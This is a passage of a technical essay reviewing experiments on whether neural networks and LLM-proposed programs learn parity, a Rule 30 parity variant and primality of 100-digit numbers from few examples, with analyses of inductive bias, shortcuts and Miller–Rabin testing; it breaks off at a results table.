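With such weights, flipping any bit changes a unit's weighted sum of the inputs by exactly 2 and reverses the parity. The sum therefore determines the parity, just as the number of ones does. Each unit's output has a small correlation with the parity, of size Δ, whose sign depends on the parity of the unit's weights. If training adjusts only the output layer, the first gradient step gives each unit an output weight proportional to this correlation. On any string, the n units together then contribute about nΔ² towards the correct label, while the random part of their sum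 grows only like √n. A network with enough units therefore labels every string correctly.

For strings of d bits, on the order of d² units are enough if their activation function levels off at a maximum value, which means 10,000 units at 100 bits, ignoring constant factors. One training step is enough when the gradient averages over all possible strings. With a finite number of examples at each step, the theorem requires on the order of d³ steps, or a million at 100 bits, again ignoring constant factors. So even with these convenient starting weights, the theorem does not guarantee that the network learns parity from 200 examples.

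Gaussian starting weights, which are standard for language models, remove the advantage. Flipping different bits now changes a unit's sum by different amounts, so strings of both parities are mixed at nearly every value of the sum. The correlation becomes exponentially small in d. Abbe and colleagues prove that gradient training then stays exponentially close to 50% accuracy unless the number of units or steps is also exponential. The theorem holds even when every gradient is an average over all strings, so more data would not help.

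The proof compares training on the real labels with hypothetical training on random labels. If the expected gradients in the two cases are almost identical, and noise in the updates hides the remaining difference, the network learns nothing about the rule. This argument works for a single fixed rule, which earlier averaging arguments could not handle. But it applies only when the loss is minus the product of label and output, and the paper's theorem for parity covers only networks with one hidden layer. Calculations on a single unit suggest the same behaviour for the commonly used hinge loss, but do not prove it.

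Their experiments used 50-bit strings, the hinge loss and a network with three hidden layers. The network learned full parity when its starting weights were ±1, and did worse as the researchers added more Gaussian noise to them. It also failed when they set a fifth of the starting weights to zero, or drew the weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2. Its success therefore depends on starting weights that happen to match the rule exactly.

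Pretraining, another way of choosing the initial weights, did not help here. The fine-tuned models were pretrained on large amounts of code, yet the best scored 51.2%. Pretraining on text about parity does not bring a network's weights close to ones that compute parity for 100 bits.

### Fitting the examples without gradients

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, removed the optimiser to separate its effect from the architecture's. Their procedure, guess-and-check, repeatedly draws all the weights at random until a network fits every training example. With small training sets, the resulting networks were about as accurate on new inputs as networks trained by SGD. In that setting, generalisation must come largely from which functions are common among the weights that fit the training data.

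Guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a network fits the data, is infeasible with 200 parity labels, because networks whose outputs are unrelated to parity would fit all of them only about once in 10^60 draws. Even if it were feasible, most of the weight settings that fit would probably compute something other than parity, because random transformers tend to compute insensitive functions, whose outputs rarely change when one input bit flips. Training without gradients would therefore probably not enable the transformer to learn parity from 200 examples.

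With much more data, a network whose weights are drawn uniformly from those that fit the data should have low error. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, bound this error for networks of width W and depth D built from units that output the larger of zero and their weighted sum. If a smaller network of width w and depth d computes the true rule, the error after n examples is at most on the order of wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms and a factor for the number of inputs. This is because the large network can contain the small one in a vast number of ways, and with enough examples these together make up more of the fitting weights than the wrong solutions do.

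A small network can compute full parity. It first counts the ones. If the count c is above 64, it replaces c with 128 − c, which has the same parity. It then does the same with 32 and 64, with 16 and 32, and so on, until only 0 or 1 remains. For example, 77 becomes 51, then 13, then 3, then 1, so 77 is odd. Seven layers of two units each are enough. But even for a network ten units wide and seven layers deep, the bound becomes meaningful only after roughly 19,000 examples, before including the factor for 100 inputs.

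A single hidden layer of 100 units can also compute full parity, so the guarantee extends to the kind of network for which Abbe and colleagues proved that gradient training fails from Gaussian weights. The optimiser is the obstacle there, because guess-and-check would eventually learn the rule, though it would take impractically long, and gradient descent would not. At 200 examples, however, the architecture's inductive bias probably prevents the network from learning parity with either optimiser.

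*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that guess-and-check can generalise worse than gradient descent in matrix factorisation, where a network reconstructs a matrix as a product of others. This happens as the network gets wider, because guess-and-check then generalises increasingly badly, whereas it improves as the network gets deeper.

### Two meanings of "simple"

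To test whether random networks' preference for easily compressed functions causes generalisation, Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the strength of that preference in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). Their networks had ten layers and computed functions of seven bits. Each function is a list of 128 labels, so there are 2^128 possible functions. They measured a function's complexity by how well a Lempel-Ziv algorithm, the kind used in zip files, compresses its list. The number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. At the usual scale of random weights, the probability of each function fell with complexity fast enough to roughly cancel this growth, so the networks produced simple and complex functions about equally often.

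Larger random weights weakened the preference. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that a random network usually computed one of them. The researchers then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs. Both fitted their training sets perfectly, but on simple targets the version with larger weights made many more errors on the other 64 inputs. On very complex targets, both did poorly. The 2023 preprint *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* measures the preference again using other measures of complexity.

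Full parity is fairly simple when measured by compressibility, but not when measured by sensitivity. With the inputs in numerical order, its labels begin 0110100110010110, and the same stretches keep recurring, which makes the sequence easy to compress. This does not contradict Mingard and colleagues, because compressibility only sets an upper limit on a function's probability, so an easily compressed function can still be rare among random networks.

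Program length gives yet another ordering:

| Rule on 100 bits | Python expression | Characters | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | x[0] | 4 | 1 |
| Full parity | sum(x)%2 | 8 | 100 |
| Majority | sum(x)>50 | 9 | 8 |
| First-half parity | sum(x[:50])%2 | 13 | 50 |
| Parity of ten hidden positions | a sum over ten listed positions | about 50 | 10 |

Without a remainder operator, a formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not" needs at least 10,000 occurrences of the input bits to compute the parity of 100 bits. A search through Python programs from shortest to longest reaches full parity before majority. A learner that tried functions in order of increasing sensitivity would reach full parity and its opposite last, because they are the only functions whose label changes when any single bit of any string is flipped.

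## Parity after one step of a cellular automaton

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update at the same time, each by the same rule applied to itself and its neighbours. In this task the cells are the bits of the input string. Singhal and colleagues update the string once and use the parity of the new string as the label. Each new bit is the exclusive-or of the left neighbour with "this bit or the right neighbour":

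x′_i = x_(i−1) ⊕ (x_i ∨ x_(i+1)).

Positions beyond either end count as zeros. The rule has eight cases:

| Left, itself, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row is 30 when read as a binary number, so this is Rule 30 in Stephen Wolfram's numbering. Rule 30 is known for chaotic patterns, but these develop over many steps, and the task uses only one.

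For the string 010, the first new bit is 0 ⊕ (0 ∨ 1) = 1, the second is 0 ⊕ (1 ∨ 0) = 1 and the third is 1 ⊕ (0 ∨ 0) = 1. The new string is 111, which has three ones, so the label is 1. For 101, the new bits are 0 ⊕ (1 ∨ 0) = 1, 1 ⊕ (0 ∨ 1) = 0 and 0 ⊕ (1 ∨ 0) = 1. The new string is 101 again, which has two ones, so the label is 0.

### A shortcut that skips the automaton

Nobody needs to run the automaton to get the label. In arithmetic mod 2, "a or b" equals a + b + ab, so each new bit is

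x_(i−1) + x_i + x_(i+1) + x_i·x_(i+1).

The label is the sum of all n new bits. An interior bit appears in three of the single-bit terms (as a left neighbour, as itself and as a right neighbour), and three copies equal one copy mod 2. The first and last bits each appear twice and cancel. This leaves

label = x_2 + … + x_(n−1) + x_1·x_2 + x_2·x_3 + … + x_(n−1)·x_n.

Put more simply, the label is the number of "01" boundaries, where a zero is followed by a one, plus the last bit, mod 2. The expression (1 + x_i)·x_(i+1) mod 2 equals 1 at such a boundary and 0 elsewhere. Adding it up over the string gives x_2 + … + x_n plus all the neighbouring products, which is the label plus x_n, mod 2. The string 010 has one boundary and ends in 0, so its label is 1. The string 101 also has one boundary but ends in 1, so its label is 0.

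If s is the string, the Python expression (s.count("01")+int(s[-1]))%2 computes this in 28 characters. The figures that Singhal and colleagues print for their length bound imply a reference program of about 290 characters. With that program, the bound guarantees 0% accuracy at 1,000 examples, while with the 28-character expression and the same confidence level, it guarantees 83%. At 200 examples, the bound is uninformative for both programs. The bound depends on the shortest program, which people can easily miss, as this example shows.

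The task differs from an ordinary parity only because of the products. Rule 150 replaces each bit with the exclusive-or of itself and its two neighbours, and it differs from Rule 30 only where a bit and its right neighbour are both ones. The same calculation for Rule 150 gives x_2 + … + x_(n−1), the parity of the interior bits, which the elimination method for hidden positions would find at once.

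### The scores

| Learner, on strings of 100 bits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B from scratch, 200 examples | 49.4% |
| Best fine-tuned language model, 200 examples | 50.8% |
| BLOOM-75M from scratch, 100,000 examples | 50.4% |
| Three open-weight models predicting labels directly | 44% to 49% |
| LLM-PV with Gemini-3.1-Pro and tools | 52.9% |
| LLM-PV with GPT-5-Thinking and tools, 100 examples | 50.1% |
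| LLM-PV with GPT-5-Thinking and tools, 200 examples | 100% |

GPT-5-Thinking found the shortcut rather than the automaton. In its published trace, it used exclusive-or to combine features including the edge bits, the number of changes between neighbouring bits, whether ones were in the majority, and the parities of the counts of pairs such as "01" and "10". It then simplified the combination that worked.

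The features for specific pairs were essential. The total number of changes is even if the first and last bits are equal and odd if they differ, so its parity adds no information to those two bits, whereas counting changes in one direction does. Several combinations of features are then correct, since the number of "10" boundaries plus the first bit gives the same label as the number of "01" boundaries plus the last bit. Ten features give only 1,024 combinations, so the chance that a wrong one fits 100 examples by accident is negligible.

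Guessing how the labels were generated would also have worked. There are 256 rules in which a cell's new value depends on itself and its two neighbours, and a script could check whether the parity of the updated string matches the labels for all of them in well under a second.

### A rule that no parity predicts

Elimination mod 2 fails here because the label has almost no correlation with any parity. Suppose we predict the label of a 100-bit string with the parity of some set of positions. The prediction is right when the label and the parity add up to 0 mod 2. If we fix the 50 bits in even positions, each product in the formula contains one fixed bit and one free bit, because no two odd positions are neighbours. The sum is then a parity of free bits, possibly inverted. If that parity contains at least one free bit, the sum is 0 for exactly half of the settings of the free bits, so the prediction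 is right for exactly half of them.

The exception is when all the free bits cancel out. Bit 1 cancels for only one value of bit 2. Once bit 2 is fixed, bit 3 cancels for only one value of bit 4, and so on up to bits 99 and 100. So all the free bits cancel for exactly one of the 2^50 settings of the even bits, and for that setting the prediction is either always right or always wrong. The correlation between the label and the parity is therefore ±2^(−50), whichever positions we chose.

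A bent function has a correlation of the same size with every parity. Bent functions exist only for strings of even length. The squared correlations of any rule with all 2^n parities add up to 1, so each correlation of a bent function must be ±2^(−n/2). No rule can have a smaller maximum correlation in absolute value. A hidden parity is the opposite extreme, with a correlation of 1 with one parity and 0 with every other.

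Combining a few bits in some other way doesn't help much. Any function of 20 bits is a weighted sum of the 2^20 parities over those bits, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 2^10. Its correlation with the label is therefore at most 2^(−40), less than one part in a trillion. Accidental correlations in a sample of 100,000 are about 0.3%, so a gradient that averages the label against features of a few bits is almost entirely noise.

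But this does not prove that gradient training must fail, because a network's features can depend on all 100 bits, and some such features are informative. For example, a learner could predict that the number of "01" boundaries is even if there are at most 24 and odd if there are more, and reverse its prediction when the last bit is 1. This crude rule is right about 58% of the time. Gemini's 52.9% is too high to be luck on 10,000 test strings. A program that used the boundary count badly could produce such a score, but no parity of input bits could. Learning is difficult for a network because it has to build something like a boundary count before the labels provide any training signal towards one.

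The label is also very sensitive to changes in the string. Flipping an interior bit changes the label exactly when its two neighbours are equal, and flipping an end bit changes it exactly when its neighbour is a one. Each happens half the time, so the average sensitivity is 50, half that of full parity. The transformers' bias towards insensitive rules therefore hurts them here too, though less than on full parity.

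### What 200 examples can determine

The label is a quadratic rule, meaning a sum mod 2 of single bits and products of two bits. A learner that knew only this could treat every product as an extra input and solve for the coefficients by elimination. At 100 bits there is one constant, 100 coefficients for single bits and 4,950 for products, or 5,051 in total. It needs about that many examples, because each label supplies one equation. Stronger assumptions reduce the number:

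| Assumption about the rule | Coefficients to find |
|---|---|
| Any quadratic rule | 5,051 |
| Products of neighbouring bits only | 200 |
| The same, with identical coefficients at every position except the two ends | 5 |

With 100 examples in the prompt, assuming that only neighbours interact is not enough, because at least 2^100 such rules fit all the examples. The learner also has to assume that every position is updated in the same way. That leaves five unknowns (a constant, one coefficient for all the bits, one for all the neighbouring products, and a correction at each end), and a couple of dozen examples will almost certainly determine them.

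Nothing in the data supports these assumptions in advance. The prompt doesn't mention neighbours, and the correct rule with its positions shuffled would be just as valid a target. GPT-5-Thinking introduced the assumptions by counting pairs such as "01", because a count treats every position the same way. Programmers often count substrings, so this approach is natural for a model trained on their code. Counting pairs would have been useless if Singhal and colleagues had shuffled the positions before showing the strings. They did not run this test, which would show directly how much of the success on this task comes from the assumptions.

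The failure with 100 examples also looks like a failure of search. Singhal and colleagues split them equally, so the proposer saw 50, which is plenty for five unknowns. The returned program scored 100% on the training examples and 50.1% on the test. With only 50 equations for 101 coefficients, a linear rule almost always fits every example in the prompt but is useless on new strings. A proposer that tries linear rules before boundary counts, as GPT-5-Thinking did in the trace, may therefore stop too early.

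The same problem arises with 100 examples in the prompt. On 100-bit strings, a linear rule fits all of them nearly 80% of the time, even though it has no real connection to the labels, whereas on 50-bit strings 100 examples almost always rule out every linear rule. This may be why the longest strings caused trouble in the October 2025 version of the experiment. LLM-PV reached 100% at all five lengths, but at 100 bits it took 27 attempts, although the usual limit was five. If each attempt had a 1 in 27 chance of success, a run of five would fail 83% of the time. The perfect score at 100 bits is therefore weaker evidence of the proposer's reliability than the perfect scores on the parities.

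Running more attempts is a legitimate remedy, because a false linear rule fails on the validation examples, and comparing 27 candidates instead of five barely weakens the statistical guarantee.

### Success at 20 bits and failure at 25

BLOOM-75M scored 99.9% on 20-bit strings after training on 100,000 examples, which covered only about a tenth of all such strings. It therefore learned the rule, or something nearly equivalent, from final labels alone rather than memorising the answers. At 25 bits it scored 50.3%, and it also stayed at chance at 30, 50 and 100 bits.

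A shortage of information does not explain the drop. A general quadratic rule has 211 coefficients at 20 bits and 326 at 25, so 100,000 examples are hundreds of times more than elimination would need. The correlations with individual parities shrink from about 0.1% at 20 bits to at most 0.02% at 25. But both are smaller than the accidental correlations in a sample of this size, so the network probably did not learn the 20-bit rule from them alone.

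The same network did no better than a lookup table on the parity of ten hidden positions in 20-bit strings. One possible reason for the difference is that BLOOM's attention favours nearby positions by design, which suits a rule made of neighbouring pairs. Another is that a random 20-bit string has only about five boundaries, so the network has to distinguish only a handful of counts.

Neither explanation accounts for a fall from 99.9% to 50.3% over five extra bits. Networks that learn parities often stay at chance for a long time and then improve suddenly, so a moderate increase in difficulty could have delayed that improvement until after the 25-bit run ended. Longer training, or runs at 21 to 24 bits, would test this.

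### Predicting the next state

Other researchers have trained networks on cellular automata, usually to predict the next state of every cell. This is much easier than predicting the parity of the next row. A 100-bit row and its successor provide 100 labels, each of which depends on only three bits. A single random row almost always contains all eight three-bit patterns, which is enough to fill in the whole table for Rule 30. *Reconstructing cellular automata rules from observations at nonconsecutive times*, a 2020 paper, calls the one-step case trivial. In the parity task, the same row provides only one label, which depends on all 100 bits.

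Transformers can handle the local part of this task: Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, proves that a single transformer block can compute any three-cell rule exactly. Attention copies the left and right neighbours to each position, and eight hidden units then recognise the eight possible patterns. Gray also trained two-layer transformers on 20,000 random rows of 101 cells, with labels for the next four states, but left out every label that directly showed the output for one of the eight patterns.

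The networks could still recover the missing output, because a wrong prediction there causes errors in later states, where the labels are visible. For two of Rule 30's eight patterns, all ten runs succeeded within 50 passes through the data. Rule 150 was harder, with 8 of 80 runs succeeding in 50 passes. Gray then trained for 220 passes on the patterns that had failed, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. On a more complicated rule, the network never recovered the missing output when it predicted only one step.

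So gradient training can find a local rule, and even fill a gap in it, when the labels are dense. For the parity task, a network would also have to combine the 100 new bits into one, and the transformers that Singhal and colleagues trained failed to learn full parity of 100 bits even without the automaton step. Labels for the new string would help only with the automaton step, which is the easier part of the problem.

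Dense labels do not guarantee success either. In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) trained convolutional networks on a two-dimensional automaton in which a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. These networks apply the same small filter everywhere on the grid, so they build in locality and position-independence, the two assumptions that the transformers lacked. A network with 25 weights can compute one step perfectly, and Springer and Kenyon worked out such weights by hand.

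They then trained 64 networks of this size from random weights, each on a million boards of 32 by 32 cells. Each network had about a billion labelled cells to learn from, but only three of the 64 (about 4.7%) learned the rule. Networks with three times as many filters succeeded more than half the time. For two steps, with networks trained on the starting and final boards but not the one in between, none of the smallest networks succeeded, and it took four times as many filters to pass 50%. For three or more steps, even 24 times as many were not enough.

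Success also depended on the starting weights. When Springer and Kenyon reversed the sign of a single weight in a set of starting weights that had led to success, training failed about 20% of the time. The proportion of live cells in the training boards mattered too, and one density made success far more likely. Sparse strings similarly help networks learn parity, for reasons that are better understood.

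These results separate the effect of inductive bias from that of the search through weight space, which the parity task combines. The small convolutional networks had the right inductive bias and ample data, so their failures come from the search. Gradients are not necessarily the cause. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) also failed to train a minimal network on three or more steps of the Game of Life, and reports similar behaviour with genetic algorithms and other gradient-free methods, but gives no figures for them.

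The choice of activation function also matters. A cell in the Game of Life is dead in the next state if it has too few or too many live neighbours, so as the count rises, the next state changes from dead to live and back to dead. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) finds that networks with polynomial activation functions, which can rise and then fall, learn one step much more easily than networks with standard ones.

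Training on many automata can also bias a transformer towards local rules. In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024), the model receives several successive states of an automaton and has to continue the sequence. The test rules never occurred in training, so the model has to infer each one from the states it is shown. With rules that read five cells each, it learned to predict the next state of 20-cell rows, but it was much worse at predicting states several steps ahead. There are 2^32 such rules, so the model cannot have stored them all. It had learned from training that one small table applies at every position, the same assumption that reduces 5,051 unknowns to five in the parity task.

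## Primality of 100-digit numbers

In the primality task, the input is a string of 100 decimal digits, and the label is 1 if the number is prime. There are about 4 × 10^97 primes of this length, too many to memorise. In a second version, the label is 1 if the number plus 47 is prime.

| Learner, on 100-digit numbers | Is x prime? | Is x + 47 prime? |
|---|---|---|
| Three transformers from scratch | 52.7% to 58.8% | 51.7% to 56.0% |
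| Three fine-tuned language models | 57.2% to 58.9% | 52.9% to 60.3% |
| Three open-weight models predicting labels directly | 47% to 53% | 58% to 61% |
| XGBoost | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| Random forest | 58.7% | 55.7% |
| TabPFN | 57.1% | 65.4% |
| BLOOM-75M from scratch, 100,000 examples | about 60% | not run |
| LLM-PV with GPT-5-Thinking and tools | 100% | 80.6% |

Most of the trained models score clearly above chance on primality, unlike on parity. How much they learned depended on which composite numbers Singhal and colleagues mixed with the primes.

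### The last digit

Only about one 100-digit number in 230 is prime, so the researchers sampled equal numbers of primes and composites. In the October 2025 version, they drew from all 100-digit composites, and a transformer trained from scratch reached about 90% accuracy. Every prime of this length ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, because a number ending in an even digit is divisible by 2 and one ending in 5 is divisible by 5. About 60% of composites end in one of the other six digits. The rule "prime if it ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9" therefore classifies all the primes and about 60% of the composites correctly, for an overall accuracy of about 80% without any arithmetic.

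The researchers also built a set in which the composites, like the primes, end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. The scores in the table come from this set, on which the best transformer trained from scratch got 58.8%.

Losing the last digit does not explain the whole drop. A network that scores 90% on the first set must reject at least half of the composites that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, because accepting more than half would by itself put its score below 90%. It should therefore score at least 75% on the second set, so the two sets, or the two training runs, probably differed in some other way too.

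The fine-tuned models did not learn the last-digit shortcut. When composites could end in any digit, the best model scored 60.5% at 100 digits, barely better than on the harder set and about 20 points below the last-digit rule. The tuning procedure may be responsible. Singhal and colleagues chose learning rates and batch sizes by training accuracy, which favours settings that memorise quickly, and the chosen peak learning rates were 100 to 500 times the rate in the from-scratch runs. A model can therefore score low on this task even when the examples contain something easy to learn.

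### What small divisors are worth

On the harder set we can calculate what a learner would gain by testing a few small divisors. Suppose it calls a number composite if 3 divides it and prime otherwise. It gets every prime right and catches a third of the composites, for an accuracy of about 67%. Each further prime p catches about 1/p of the composites that are left. (The prime 5 drops out because no number in the set ends in 0 or 5.)

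| Primes tested as divisors | Composites that slip through | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 67% |
| 3 and 7 | 57% | 72% |
| 3 to 13 | 47% | 76% |
| 3 to 29 | 39% | 80.6% |
| 3 to 47 | 34% | 83.0% |
| 3 to 1,000 | 19% | 90% |
| 3 to 1,000,000 | 9% | 95% |

None of the trained models reached the first row, even when BLOOM-75M was given 100,000 examples. People check divisibility by 3 by adding up the digits. This works because every power of 10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so a number and its digit sum leave the same remainder. The rule is closely related to full parity, because adding 1 to any digit changes the remainder and a learner has to combine all 100 digits. If it leaves out one digit, the rule's accuracy falls from 67% to about 52%, and if it leaves out two, the rule is barely better than guessing. The transformers that failed to add 100 bits mod 2 were therefore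 unlikely to add 100 digits mod 3.

The models' scores of up to 60% are too high to be luck on 10,000 test numbers, but they probably don't come from partial knowledge of divisibility. XGBoost, the best baseline, adds up decision trees that each read a few digits, and a few digits of a 100-digit number contain almost no information about whether 3, 7 or 11 divides it. The scores also barely depend on length, although a digit sum gets harder to learn as the number gets longer. The best transformer trained from scratch got 59.9% on 20-digit numbers and 58.8% on 100-digit ones. A more likely explanation is that the composites still differed from the primes in some simple way, for example if the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9 were not equally common among them. Counting how often each digit occurs in each position, separately for primes and composites, would test this. Until someone does, the rise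 from 50% to 60% is poor evidence that the networks learned any number theory.

### Networks trained on other number-theoretic functions

Networks can learn divisibility when they have far more data, though they learn it piecemeal. In *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2024), François Charton trained small transformers to output the largest number that divides two given integers. Each network learned a list of divisors and answered with the largest one that divided both inputs. The list consisted of products of the divisors of the number base and a few small primes. In base 10, divisibility by 2, 4, 5 or 10 is visible in the last one or two digits, and the networks learned such divisors first. They learned primes like 3, for which divisibility depends on every digit, later in training if at all.

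The choice of examples mattered as much in Charton's experiments as it does in the primality task. With uniformly drawn inputs, the best network got 38 of the greatest common divisors up to 100 right. Making small inputs more common raised this to 73, and also making larger divisors more common as answers raised it to 91. Uniform sampling rarely produces pairs with a large greatest common divisor, so a network trained that way sees few such pairs.

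David Lowry-Duda's *Studying number theory with deep learning* (2025) trains networks on numbers represented by their remainders after division by the first 100 primes instead of by their digits. A remainder of 0 indicates that the number is divisible by that prime. One target was whether a number is squarefree, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it. About 61% of numbers are squarefree, so always answering yes scores 61%. The network reached about 70%, and Lowry-Duda traced its skill mainly to the remainders for the smallest primes. The rule "squarefree if odd" explains this accuracy. It scores 70% because about 81% of odd numbers are squarefree, compared with only 41% of even numbers. A harder target was the Möbius function, which is 0 for numbers that are not squarefree and otherwise +1 or −1 depending on whether the number of prime factors is even or odd.

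In both studies, a network with a respectable score had learned to test for a few small divisors rather than apply the definition of a prime. A learner that improves step by step tends to stop at this kind of partial sieve, which tests only small primes, because each extra prime raises accuracy by less than the one before. On the balanced primality set, testing the first prime adds 17 points of accuracy, while testing all the primes between 1,000 and a million adds five in total.

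### From digit rules to the Miller–Rabin test

The proposer got past the sieve by changing its hypothesis. The published trace, which comes from a 100-example session in the ChatGPT web interface rather than a scored run, shows how well each step did. Checking whether the number was odd could not work because every number in the set is odd. Divisibility by 3 matched 75% of the labels, and predictors based on remainders for several divisors matched 98%. The model then wrote a Miller–Rabin primality test, which matched all 100.

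The 98% is suspiciously high. A sieve would have to test every prime up to about a trillion to reach 98% accuracy on new numbers, although a much smaller one could reach it on 100 examples by luck. More likely, the predictor gave each remainder the label it had most often in the sample, which can amount to memorisation. With a divisor near 1,000, almost every one of the 100 examples has a remainder that no other example shares, so a table of remainders would fit 97% or 98% of labels assigned by coin toss. The clue that led the model to primality may therefore have been partly an accident of the sample. This did no harm, because the model could check the guess directly.

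The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a number N is prime without looking for its divisors. It uses arithmetic mod N, in which only the remainder after division by N counts. If N is prime, a^(N−1) equals 1 for any a that is not a multiple of N, and the only numbers whose square is 1 are 1 and −1 (that is, N − 1). The test divides N − 1 by 2 until an odd number d is left, computes a^d, and squares the result repeatedly until the exponent is back at N − 1. If N is prime, the resulting sequence either starts with 1 or contains −1 before the first 1.

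For N = 13, N − 1 is 12 and d is 3. With a = 2, the sequence starts with 8, and 8² = 64 leaves a remainder of 12, which is −1 modulo 13, so 13 passes. For N = 341, d is 85, and 2^85 leaves a remainder of 32. The next term is 32² = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 1. Since 32 is neither 1 nor −1 modulo 341 but its square is 1, 341 cannot be prime, and it is in fact 11 × 31. 2^340 also leaves a remainder of 1, so checking only that power would not have shown that 341 is composite.

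A composite number passes the test for at most a quarter of the possible values of a. The probability that it passes for all of 20 random values is therefore at most 4^(−20), about one in a trillion. For a 100-digit number, testing each value takes about 330 squarings, which a computer does in well under a second.

The speed matters because LLM-PV rejects programs that don't return an answer. Most programming textbooks test primality by trial division, which tries every possible divisor up to the square root of the number. Galanti illustrates the search with a simulated trace that ends in this program. Trial division is correct, but the square root of a 100-digit number can be close to 10^50, and at a billion divisions a second, testing a single prime would take more than 10^32 years. Trial division may also be why GPT-5-Thinking failed on primality without tools, since a model that cannot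 run its function is less likely to detect that it never finishes.

### Recognising a concept and learning one

No one can learn the Miller–Rabin test from 100 labelled numbers alone. Every correct primality test produces the same labels, so the examples contain no information about repeated squaring or square roots of 1. The labels also carry at most 100 bits, while a compact Miller–Rabin program of 300 characters takes 2,100 bits to write in ASCII. A learner with no knowledge of number theory would need another source for the remaining information.

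The examples don't determine the function. The rule "no divisor below a trillion" accepts about 4% of the composites in the set, so it mislabels 2% of new numbers. But about one in eight samples with 50 composites contains none of that 4%, and the rule then fits every label. The examples gave the proposer no reason to choose primality over this rule or a thousand similar ones. It chose primality because that is a famous concept, and the perfect score on 10,000 test numbers confirms that the choice was correct.

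Choosing among familiar concepts takes little data. If the model knew a million named properties of whole numbers, 20 bits would be enough to pick one out, and an unrelated property would match 100 labels by luck about once in 10^30 tries. The last digits may help too. In the harder set every number ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, which would happen by chance in a random sample of 100 numbers about once in 10^40 tries. Restricting the composites removed a shortcut for the networks, but it left an obvious hint for a model that has read how people construct primality problems. (The primes alone would give a similar hint in the unrestricted set.)

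The 100% score on primality therefore measures how well GPT-5-Thinking recognises a concept it already knew. That ability is useful, and the model did have to work out which concept applied. But a transformer that starts from random weights has no prior knowledge of primality, so the gap between 100% and 59% reflects what GPT-5-Thinking already knew at least as much as how the two methods use 200 examples.

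*Is Programming by Example Solved by LLMs?* gives some reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere. It tested whether language models can infer programs from inputs and outputs alone in three domains: operations on lists of numbers, text-editing macros and simple graphics programs. Pretrained and instruction-tuned models did poorly. Fine-tuning helped a great deal, but only on problems not too far from those in the fine-tuning data. Adapting a model to a small set of new problems, without giving it their solutions, narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar problems. GPT-5-Thinking is much better at proposing programs and can run code, so the low scores don't apply to it, though the dependence on familiar problems might.

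### Adding 47

The shifted task is a direct check because it uses the same arithmetic in an unfamiliar problem. Given a working primality test, the correct program needs only three more characters, to test int(x)+47 instead of int(x). Yet LLM-PV scored 80.6%. When the researchers repeated the task with five wordings of the prompt, it scored 77.9%, 81.8%, 83.0%, 83.0% and 86.7%. On ordinary primality, it scored 100% with all five.

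Validation would almost certainly have selected a correct program, so in six runs of up to five proposals each, the model apparently never produced one. If all 30 proposals had the same chance of being correct, that chance is probably below 10%.

A short script could have found the rule in seconds, but the proposer seems to have lacked the idea of trying one. The script would take the roughly 50 examples with label 1 and test whether x + c is prime for every c from 0 to 1,000, dropping each c at the first failure. Only c = 47 would survive, because a wrong value would have to make x + c prime for all of those examples by chance.

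The observed scores look like those of partial sieves. Testing divisibility by the primes up to 29 gives 80.6%, up to 37 gives 81.8% and up to 47 gives 83.0%. But this match is weak evidence, because the values for successive primes are so close in this range that almost any score would fall within about half a point of one. The paper does not print a selected program for this task, so the idea that the programs were sieves remains an inference.

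It is at least a plausible one, because a proposer could find such a sieve without suspecting a shift. If x + 47 is prime, 3 does not divide it, so x never leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. Likewise, x never leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, 8 when divided by 11, or 5 when divided by 13. In 50 positive examples, each of these is usually the only remainder missing for its divisor. A program that rejects numbers with any of these four remainders would score 76% without containing the number 47. For primes from 17 up, other remainders are often missing by chance too, so a proposer would have weaker evidence and some of its guesses would be wrong.

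A proposer that had found all four missing remainders could also have computed the shift by looking for a single number that leaves them all. By the Chinese remainder theorem, remainders for 3, 7, 11 and 13 determine a number up to multiples of their product, 3,003, and here that number is −47.

The last-digit restriction probably applied to the shifted task too, although Singhal and colleagues state it only for the ordinary task. Without it, a rule that checks only whether x ends in 0, 2, 4 or 6, and so whether x + 47 ends in 7, 9, 1 or 3, would score about 80%, almost exactly what LLM-PV scored. The other learners' scores are indirect evidence that the restriction applied. XGBoost should easily find a last-digit rule worth 80% in 200 examples, but it scored 59.3%, and the best baseline, TabPFN, reached only 65.4%.

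Singhal and colleagues read the 80.6% as a sign that LLM-PV is "often discovering a transferable computational structure" and not merely memorising patterns of primes. This is half right. If the structure had transferred fully, accounting for the shift would have taken only one constant, and accuracy would not have fallen by 13 to 22 points. They also argue that a strategy that treats the label as a direct property of the digits of x must fail on this task. That claim is too strong, since the sieve on remainders of x is such a strategy and scores 76% with four primes.

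However, the proposer cannot have recalled that x never leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, or 8 when divided by 11, because those remainders depend on the researchers' choice of 47 as the offset. If the selected programs were sieves, the proposer worked out the remainders from the examples. The 80.6% would then be better evidence of learning from 200 examples than the 100% on the original task. Running the task with a dozen different offsets and printing the programs would show whether the proposer worked them out.

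## Pattern matching, palindromes and balanced brackets

Gradient training partly succeeds at finding a fixed pattern in a string and at recognising palindromes, which read the same in both directions. Singhal and colleagues report these best scores, in percent, after training on 200 examples of each length:

| Task and learner | 20 bits | 25 bits | 30 bits | 50 bits | 100 bits |
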